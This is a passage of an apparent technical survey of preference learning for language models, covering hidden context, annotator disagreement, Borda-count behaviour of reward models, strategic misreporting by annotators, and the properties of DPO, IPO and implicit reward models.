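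Developers can record hidden context and include it in the reward model's input, but the model must also learn to use it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Some of the answers were written with access to facts about the participants' lives. Existing reward models that received the same facts predicted the participants' clear preferences 58.8% of the time on average. A model trained on judgments of this kind reached 72.8%.

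A judgment can also depend on which other response is shown. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, marked whether each response left out something relevant, largely by looking at what the other response contained. The dataset includes both responses, so an overseer can check for this effect. A pairwise preference model could learn it, but a scalar model can't because it scores each response alone. The formula u(a, z) also omits the effect, since a's utility there doesn't depend on b.

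### What the fitted scores rank by

Siththaranjan and colleagues supply the proof that fitted scores follow the Borda count when comparisons are unlimited and every pair is equally common. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score can lower the loss, which requires

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a ≻ c),

where both sums run over every other response c. The left side is the total of a's predicted win probabilities, and the right side is the total of its actual ones. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher actual total, which is what the Borda count measures.

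Siththaranjan and colleagues compare Borda count with average utility, the mean of u(a, z) over all contexts. They show that Borda count replaces the response's utility in each context with its percentile among all the responses. An answer that someone finds slightly better than the rest therefore counts the same as one they find far better. This isn't always a defect because, as they point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

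The two rankings agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every response. More exactly, the differences between u(a, z) and a's average must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution, which must also meet a mild condition that rules out odd cases. Passing noise may well satisfy this, but differences between people usually don't, because some responses divide people much more than others.

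Scores can also disagree with average utility when a majority favours the better response in every pair. In one of the paper's examples, response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the others, and C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other two. But B gets the highest score because 90% prefer it to C, while only 60% prefer A to C.

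### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot is trained to mention the grant less. This helps most users a little but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

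Suppose that 20% of users gain 10 from seeing the information and 80% lose 1. The average effect is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2,

so including it is better on average. But only 20% of judgments favour including it, and the fitted score difference is

ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

The second calculation does not use the size of the gain. If low-income students gained 1 instead of 10, the average effect would be −0.6, but the score difference would still be −1.39.

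Even if people choose the worse response less often when the difference matters more to them, their combined votes can hide how much it matters. Suppose each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with these utilities. Low-income students then choose the grant information almost every time, and high-income students choose it 27% of the time. Their combined vote is 41.5%, which gives a score difference of −0.34, still the wrong sign. A population in which every user loses 0.34 in utility from the grant information would produce the same vote, so an overseer who has only the comparisons cannot tell the two populations apart.

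### Why a better algorithm doesn't help

No method that receives only anonymous comparisons can always rank responses by average utility. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues uses only two responses, a and b. Response a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of +1. In another, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. In both populations, half of the judgments favour b. Since the data are the same, any deterministic method returns the same ranking for both populations, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

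This proof assumes that people always choose the response they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method still fails when choices are noisy. Its version of the proof covers any rule, including Bradley–Terry, in which the chance of choosing a response varies continuously with its advantage.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can get. They put every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and let each user follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a number β sets how closely choices track utility. At β = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any method there are populations where the best achievable average utility exceeds the method's result by a factor of at least

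(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the factor for the Borda winner is never more than twice this, or about 5.1. These are worst cases, and most populations may lose far less. However, the guarantee for Borda applies only when the policy is free to move as far as it likes from its starting model. With a limit on that movement, Gölz and colleagues find that the loss from RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and that some ways of choosing pairs remove any bound that depends on β alone.

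All of this treats average utility as the target. Someone who thinks each person should have an equal vote, however strongly they feel, might accept the outcome in the student-aid example. Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is the natural target but say that how to combine people's interests is a social and policy question.

Borda count is hard to defend even as a voting rule, because the result depends on which responses the developers happened to sample. In one of the paper's examples, two equally large groups favour different responses, and a third response makes up 2% of the data. Raising its share to 4% changes which of the other two the fitted scores rank first, even with unlimited data. The paper also reports a test on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using estimates of how strongly different groups favoured each answer. Changing how often each answer appeared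 in comparisons changed the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136.

### Incentives to misreport

Borda count also rewards some kinds of lying. Suppose three annotators rank A first, B second and C last, while two others prefer B, then A, then C. With honest labels, A wins 60% of comparisons against B and 100% against C, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so A gets the top score. If the two who favour B pretend that A is worse than C, A's win rate against C drops to 60% and B comes first. An overseer who reads the labels sees only that two people seem to dislike A.

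Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find the same weakness in methods designed for annotators with different preferences. In their worst case, one dishonest annotator ruins the policy for everyone by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't affect anyone's utility. They also prove that any method that makes honesty always the best strategy can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best average utility for k annotators. People who rate an assistant they use themselves have more reason to misreport their preferences than paid contractors, who may have little reason to do so.

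### Indifference or opposed camps

Suppose half of all judgments favour a over b. The annotators might all have no preference and pick at random, or half might firmly want a and the other half b. A company might reasonably ignore the pair in the first case, but in the second it has to disappoint one group or give different users different answers.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows which data can separate such cases. It adds a third possibility, that annotators do have a preference each time but it changes between occasions.

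| Population | Judgments for a | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with their earlier answer | Answers "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Anonymous forced choices provide only the first two columns of figures, which are the same for all three populations. Even a perfect pairwise preference model doesn't distinguish them, since it returns 50% in every row. But a pairwise model does preserve more information than a scalar one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers could use its probabilities to apply several voting rules, including Borda count and majority-based rules, without retraining it. Developers couldn't apply a rule that counts how many people rank each response first, because different sets of rankings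 can produce the same pairwise probabilities.

Asking the same people twice separates the camps from the other two cases. To measure lasting disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues code a choice of a as +1 and a choice of b as −1, with 0 for no preference. They take each annotator's average answer over imagined repetitions and let τ be the variance of these averages between annotators. Then

(rate at which two annotators disagree) − (rate at which one annotator disagrees with themselves) = τ/2.

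For the two camps, the difference is 50% and τ is 1, while for the other two populations it is 0. Distinguishing indifference from wavering requires a "no preference" option.

The same formula works for uneven votes. In the student-aid example without noise, two randomly chosen users disagree 32% of the time and a user asked twice never changes their answer, so τ is 0.64. This is the highest value that a 20–80 split allows, so the overseer can tell that there is a lasting minority but not how much it stands to gain. If choices are noisy, repeated questions give some information about the size of the gain, because people with more at stake reverse themselves less often. But a user who gains 7 chooses the grant information 99.9% of the time, which is hard to tell from the 99.995% of a user who gains 10.

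Testing individual pairs this way takes many labels. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues gave each pair 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 repeated ones, plus the same number of labels with a "no preference" option. Using a rule that combined all three kinds of label, they could reliably determine whether to treat the disagreement as noise, personalize the answer, or ask people again. With ordinary labels alone, the rule did little better than chance. Preference datasets have far fewer labels per pair. A developer could still get a good estimate of the dataset's average τ by repeating one question for each of several thousand pairs, but this wouldn't show which pairs are divisive.

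Linking one person's answers to different questions is less demanding. Shirali and colleagues show that with two labels from each annotator, on different prompts, developers can train a model to predict how a person's answers are related. They can then use the model to estimate how much people's utilities vary, as long as it generalizes well. If every type of user labels every pair and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, developers can also learn the average utility.

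### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined disagreement in two datasets. They obtained the individual labels, whereas earlier releases had contained only combined labels.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, and each either called one response slightly or significantly better or declared a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Its annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

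A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

These rates don't show that the disagreement is lasting. If all annotators shared the same preferences but each picked the wrong response 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs with four annotators would contain a disagreement. The argument that the disagreement isn't just noise depends on the researchers' reading of the examples, from which they sorted the causes into ten categories.

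| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

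The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators must choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are sensible readings of the request, but the data don't show which one the annotator had in mind.

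Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements therefore reflect individual tastes rather than annotator error. The first claim is well supported, because three of the researchers labelled 50 new examples from each dataset and agreed moderately well on the causes. But reading examples cannot establish the second claim. When two responses differ greatly in length, a reader can always attribute a disagreement to verbosity, even if an annotator was distracted and would choose differently the next day. Asking the same annotators to judge the same examples again would test the second claim.

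### How scalar models score divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether scalar reward models can be used to detect divisive pairs. They trained several models based on Llama 3 8B, some on majority labels and some on every individual label, and also tested two larger reward models that other teams had released.

One of their models was trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. On diverging pairs the gap was 1.22, about halfway between, and it was wider, at 1.34, on the diverging pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

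The researchers tested whether score gaps could flag divisive pairs, treating a smaller gap between a pair's two scores as a sign of disagreement. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the method rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair that annotators agreed on. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the scalar models and both datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, so an overseer who picked out pairs with small gaps would do no better than by picking at random. With the weakest model, the divisive pair had the larger gap about 60% of the time.

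Bradley–Terry models trained on every label still scored only 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, so merging labels by majority vote doesn't explain this result. With so few labels per pair, a model has to rely on patterns from other pairs. If longer answers usually win, for example, a large difference in length widens the gap between the scores, and people's tastes may differ most on those pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, they propose to address the problem with models that return a spread of scores for each response.

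Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. When annotators were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among refusals, it favoured those that suggested professional help over those that plainly stated the model couldn't comply.

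Annotator disagreement also matters when testing finished models. Zhang and colleagues manually checked the 50 prompts they estimated to be the most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model. In 21 of them, some models had complied while others had refused, and the judge scored the complying answers higher every time. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost in five. A developer who makes a model refuse whenever a substantial minority objects would therefore lower the model's benchmark score.

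### The case for treating disagreement as noise

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people often disagree with themselves when they repeat a judgment, and reward models improved when the Skywork team removed or reversed suspicious labels. If most disagreement is noise of this kind, averaging it away is right, and a model that reproduced it would be less useful.

*RE-PO* (2025) offers the most direct evidence for this view because it uses the annotator identities in MultiPref. The method estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to labels from unreliable annotators. Llama 3 8B trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.1% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, versus 36.7% with ordinary DPO. The method rated most annotators as reliable and discounted the labels of a sizeable group.

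These gains show that an automatic judge rates answers higher when some annotators are discounted, but not that those annotators were careless. Someone who consistently wants something different from the majority can look just as unreliable as someone who clicks at random. In the student-aid example, such a method could give the low-income students low weights and push the score for grant information further down. Checking the discounted annotators for consistency would separate the careless ones from those with settled minority views, because careless people contradict themselves more often.

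A clear criterion reduces disagreement without discarding anyone's labels. In *PrivacyAlign*, where all the pairs concern privacy, two annotators chose the same response 78.1% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, which covers many kinds of requests. The two studies calculated kappa differently, so the comparison is rough, but we would expect such a gap if some of the disagreement in general datasets comes from annotators applying different criteria rather than from noise or a deep conflict of values.

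### Datasets that keep identities

Several recent projects keep the information needed to study these questions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for publishing individual labels, notes that HelpSteer2 was first released with only average scores and has since added the individual annotations. *BA-DPO* (2026) trains on MultiPref, keeping each judgment separate and linked to its evaluator, but it drops all ties, which were 26% of the judgments. The remaining data can still reveal a lasting minority, but they no longer include direct evidence of indifference.

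The largest of these datasets is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and each annotator took part in many conversations, so researchers can see how a group divides and whether the same people keep ending up on the same side. About 44% of the judgments include a written explanation, which can reveal the criterion the annotator used.

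In preliminary work, the team found a problem that knowing annotators' identities can't solve. They surveyed 15,000 people and found wide differences in the values people wanted responses to express, for example between religious and secular outlooks. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and sets of four answers from one model usually included none that expressed traditional values. If a grieving person asks for comfort and all the candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator can't choose a religious one, so the label records a preference about something else, such as length or tone.

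Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60% on average. The team used this approach to build the dataset.

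## Training without a separate reward model

Richer preference data helps an overseer only if training doesn't reduce it to one score per response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) still gives every response a single score, which its loss calculates from the policy's own probabilities. DPO trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, which removes only the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as eliminating the need for explicit reward modeling, and people sometimes call such methods reward-free. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

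Direct preference estimation means learning preference probabilities for pairs of responses without first scoring each response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is not a form of it, despite the similar name.

### Deriving DPO

RLHF looks for a policy that earns high scores without drifting far from its starting model. For a given prompt, let π(a) be the probability that the policy gives response a, and let π_ref(a) be the starting model's probability. RLHF maximizes the average of

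r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

over the policy's own responses. The second term is the penalty for drift, and β sets its weight. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(b) e^(r(b)/β).

The sum, Z, runs over every possible response b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. No policy can do better than π*, because the quantity that RLHF maximizes equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π and π* are identical.

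Suppose the starting model gives response a 90% of the time and response b 10% of the time, and a scores 0 while b scores 2. With β = 1, the best policy gives a 55% of the time and b 45%. With β = 0.5, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is smaller, and b's share rises to 86%.

For a real language model, Z is a sum over far too many responses to compute. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by solving the formula for the reward:

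r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z.

In the example with β = 1, the first term is −0.49 for a and 1.51 for b. Both are 0.49 below the original scores, which is the value of log Z, but they still differ by exactly 2. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so β log Z cancels:

P(a ≻ b) = σ(β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π*(b)/π_ref(b))).

Developers can now fit the policy to the comparisons directly. For a winner w and a loser l, the DPO loss is

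loss = −log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))).

This is the usual reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of r. That quantity, the implicit reward, is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Training puts the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. The policy doesn't have to generate any responses during training.

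The method worked well in early tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When people compared summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred those from a DPO policy to those from a PPO policy 58% of the time.

### The same assumption in a different place

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the starting model gives every response some probability, any set of score differences corresponds to some policy, so in principle the substitution doesn't limit which score differences DPO can represent. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues add that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as best-fitting scores exist. With unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution, DPO therefore has the same blind spots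 as a scalar reward model. In the student-aid example, it would also train the chatbot to mention the grant less.

The three-annotator cycle is not visible in a DPO policy. With equal numbers of judgments on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for A, B and C are equal, so their implicit rewards must be equal too. The ratios π(A)/π_ref(A), π(B)/π_ref(B) and π(C)/π_ref(C) are therefore the same, and the three responses keep the relative odds they had under the starting model. If the starting model produced them in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, the trained policy does too.

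The training log doesn't help either. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on these comparisons is already as low as it can go. An overseer would see a prompt on which training achieved nothing. (The loss depends only on relative odds, so the three responses could all become rarer together without affecting it.)

Real policies can't represent every distribution, and this makes DPO differ from RLHF. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can go wrong even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data are unlimited. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the starting model gives each a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making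 the first response more likely always makes the second less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises θ to fit that preference, which makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 1, the probabilities of the three responses become about 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. A separate reward model could learn all three scores correctly from the same data, and reinforcement learning with those scores would lower θ.

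A language model has billions of parameters, so its constraints are much looser, but it still can't adjust every response independently. Gopalan and colleagues add extra variables to the DPO loss to correct for this, and their version matched held-out human preferences better than ordinary DPO. An implicit reward can therefore be wrong because of the comparisons or because of the policy's limits, and an overseer who looks only at the policy can't tell which.

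### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object to DPO for a different reason. If every recorded judgment favours a over b, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards grows, so the policy that minimises the loss never gives b, however large β is. Unanimous judgments are common because datasets often hold only one judgment per pair. Even if 80% of people prefer a, three judgments will all favour a about half the time.

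Standard RLHF has the same flaw in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that its reward models tend to underfit such data, which keeps the scores finite and the policy closer to its starting model. DPO loses this unintended protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), doesn't convert preference probabilities to log odds. It maximizes the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent μ, minus the same penalty for drift. The opponent is a policy too, usually the one that wrote the responses in the dataset. Developers can train for this goal with a loss that resembles DPO's:

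loss = (log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) − 1/(2β))².

For each judgment, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between the winner and the loser widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest when the winner leads by ½. If 70% of judgments favour a and 30% favour b, IPO's targets of +½ and −½ average out to a gap of 0.2 in favour of a. If all of them favour a and the starting model gives each response half the time, IPO with β = 1 settles on 62% for a and 38% for b, while DPO would go to 100% for a.

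*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, calls IPO "preference model free" because its derivation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. That is true, but IPO still ranks responses by one number each. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that the standard way to reach their goal would be RLHF with the reward

r(a) = average of P(a ≻ b) when μ chooses b.

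*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also writes IPO as RLHF with this reward. If the opponent gives every response equally often, the reward ranks responses by Borda count. Otherwise the ranking can depend on the opponent, as the three-annotator cycle shows. The table gives each response's win rate, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie.

| Opponent's answer | A | B | C | Ranking |
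|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | C, A, B |
| Always B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | A, B, C |
| Always C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | B, C, A |
| Each equally often | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Three-way tie |

Each of the first three rankings matches that of one annotator. An opponent that always answers C gives annotator 2's ranking, with B first, and one that always answers A gives annotator 3's, with C first. The choice of opponent therefore determines whose preferences win, although the people making it may not have realized this.

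The effect can be large. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives each response a third of the time, the best policy against an opponent that always answers C gives B 82% of the time, C 15% and A 3%. (The IPO loss needs comparisons among all three responses, so in practice the opponent must sometimes give A and B as well. One that answers C 98% of the time produces the same ranking.)

An overseer of an IPO-trained policy therefore needs to know which model wrote the compared responses and how often it gave each kind, because the preference probabilities alone don't determine the result. If that model changes along with the policy, responses no longer have fixed scores. The survey notes that an online version of IPO is equivalent to a form of Nash learning.

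Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if DPO or IPO improves the policy on prompts where the starting model was poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the starting model was already ideal. Both losses push the policy to change equally on every prompt, including those where no change was needed. Overseers should therefore also test prompts that the starting model handled well.

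### What an overseer gains and loses

Dropping the reward model removes one model that could be wrong. In RLHF, the policy generates new responses during training, and the reward model scores them even though they may be unlike anything in its own training data. DPO uses only responses that someone compared, so an overseer can read everything that directly shaped the policy. The labels can still be wrong, and the policy can still generalize badly from them.

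DPO leaves the overseer without a standalone scorer to query. Its training logs show implicit rewards only for pairs in the dataset, while RLHF's logs show which new responses earned high scores as training went on. Anyone with both the policy and its starting model can calculate the implicit reward of a new response, but an outsider may have only the finished policy. According to *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models for reliability, people without the starting model usually assume that π_ref equals 1 for every response. The score then depends only on how likely the policy is to give the response, which can reverse the ranking of two responses. If training raises one response from 40% to 50% and another from 1% to 20%, the second has by far the higher implicit reward, but the first gets the higher score.

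The implicit reward also can't diverge from the policy. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) presents this as an advantage, since a separate reward model can become misaligned with the policy as the policy changes, while the implicit reward stays aligned. This may well be useful for choosing training data, the paper's purpose, but it is a drawback for oversight. If a policy has learned to favour confident errors over cautious truths, its implicit reward scores those errors higher too. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons may share the mistake, but it could score the responses differently.

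Log ratios can also be misleading for very unlikely text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, treat the difference between any two language models as an implicit reward. They find that raw log ratios can be large for tokens (words or pieces of words) that neither model would ever produce. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 10% to 90% has a log ratio of only 2.2. They therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, so that only differences that affect behaviour count.

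A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the implicit reward also splits into a contribution from each token. A scalar reward model doesn't provide this breakdown. The contributions show an overseer where the policy changed, but not which words the annotators liked, because DPO fits only the total for each response. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the contributions during a training run and found that the top fifth of tokens at earlier stages overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns of a related mismatch in models that learn from whether a whole answer is correct and are then used to score unfinished ones.

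### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

In an early comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured how often implicit and explicit reward models (the ordinary kind, with a separate output for the score) pick the response that people prefer. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

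On familiar data, explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across five settings with a shift in the data, the implicit models' accuracy fell by an average of 3% and at most 7%. They also did worse in tests that changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

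Differences of a few points can add up when a reward model labels new training data. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, then ran two more rounds in which a reward model ranked the policy's new responses and the policy trained on those rankings. The final policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 13.86% with an explicit reward model and 11.13% with the implicit reward, compared with 10.09% after the first DPO training. This part of the study used a single small model, so the size of the gap may differ for larger ones.

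A policy can perform well even when its scorer is weak, because it only has to write good responses of its own, not rank responses that other models or people wrote. Rafailov and colleagues took summarizers trained on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO policy beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and the PPO policy did so 26% of the time.

### Why implicit rewards generalize differently

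The accuracy gap is odd because the two kinds of reward model are nearly identical. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models that have the same language model, data and loss. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden representation (embedding) of the whole response, while the implicit model uses the probabilities of the response's tokens.

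Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. This contradicts one proposed explanation, that it has to learn to write them, which is harder than recognition alone. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one while the policy's chance of giving a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If the starting model has a one in 10²⁰ chance of solving a problem and δ/β is 10, the trained policy's chance can still be below one in 10¹⁵.

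They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it didn't produce a single valid route when used as a policy to generate routes.

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. Suppose a training comparison favours "Yes" over "No", and "Sure" never appears in the data. If hidden representations stay fixed, one training step changes an explicit model's score for a new response by an amount proportional to

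h(new) · (h(w) − h(l)),

where h is the hidden representation and the dot is the inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. "Sure" probably has a representation closer to that of "Yes" than to that of "No", so its score goes up too.

For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so making one wording more likely can make another wording of the same answer less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed representations, training never changes the relative odds of two tokens that are missing from the data. The implicit model therefore ranks such tokens with exactly 50% accuracy, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if their representations are well organized.

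One test of this idea used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The training data favoured four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of model learned these preferences perfectly, and the explicit models also ranked new paraphrases with 100% accuracy. The implicit models scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. Training them to prefer certain ways of agreeing had taught them to rank other ways of agreeing below disagreement.

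Results on ordinary datasets are less extreme. The table shows average accuracy for reward models based on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
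| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row fits the explanation well if, as Razin and colleagues assume, the two mathematics benchmarks differ mainly in wording. The second row is a cleaner test because only the wording changed, but it gives weaker support. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by 4.4, so the gap between them narrowed. Razin and colleagues suggest that held-out pairs already differ from the training pairs more in wording than in subject, which would explain why the implicit models scored lower even before the rewording. But Lin and colleagues, who also used UltraFeedback, found no such gap on familiar data. Differences in how the two teams trained their models may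 explain the conflicting results.

The third row shows that implicit rewards are not always worse on unfamiliar data. After training on chat, the implicit models were almost 10 points better on mathematics and code, which Lin and colleagues left to future work. Razin and colleagues don't explain this advantage, but they expect that factors besides wording play a part.

Later results are inconclusive. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 55.4, compared with 68.0 for a Skywork explicit reward model built on the same base. The two were trained on different data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the implicit reward. An overseer who has only an implicit reward can test it with little effort by rewording two responses without changing their meaning. If their order reverses,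 the score depends on the wording.

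## Models of pairwise preference

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns P(a ≻ b), the probability that a randomly chosen judgment favours the first. This is direct preference estimation in the strict sense, because the model never scores a response on its own. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) start with a language model prompted to pick the better of two summaries, then train it further on human comparisons.

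For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is −log P(w ≻ l). This is the reward-model loss, except that P need not come from a difference between two scores. With enough judgments of every pair, the model returns the vote shares. In the three-annotator cycle, it would return 2/3 for each of the three majorities and reach the lowest possible loss. However, because it can fit any table of probabilities, it can also fit more of the noise in the judgments than a reward model can.

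Munos and colleagues point out that a pairwise model's prediction for responses A and B essentially doesn't depend on which responses the developers compared, whereas a reward model's scores do. An overseer can therefore check that prediction against new votes on A and B without knowing how the developers sampled the other pairs.

### Cost and order of presentation

A pairwise model has to compare every pair of responses, which takes 10 comparisons for five responses and 4,950 for a hundred, whereas a scalar reward model scores each response once.

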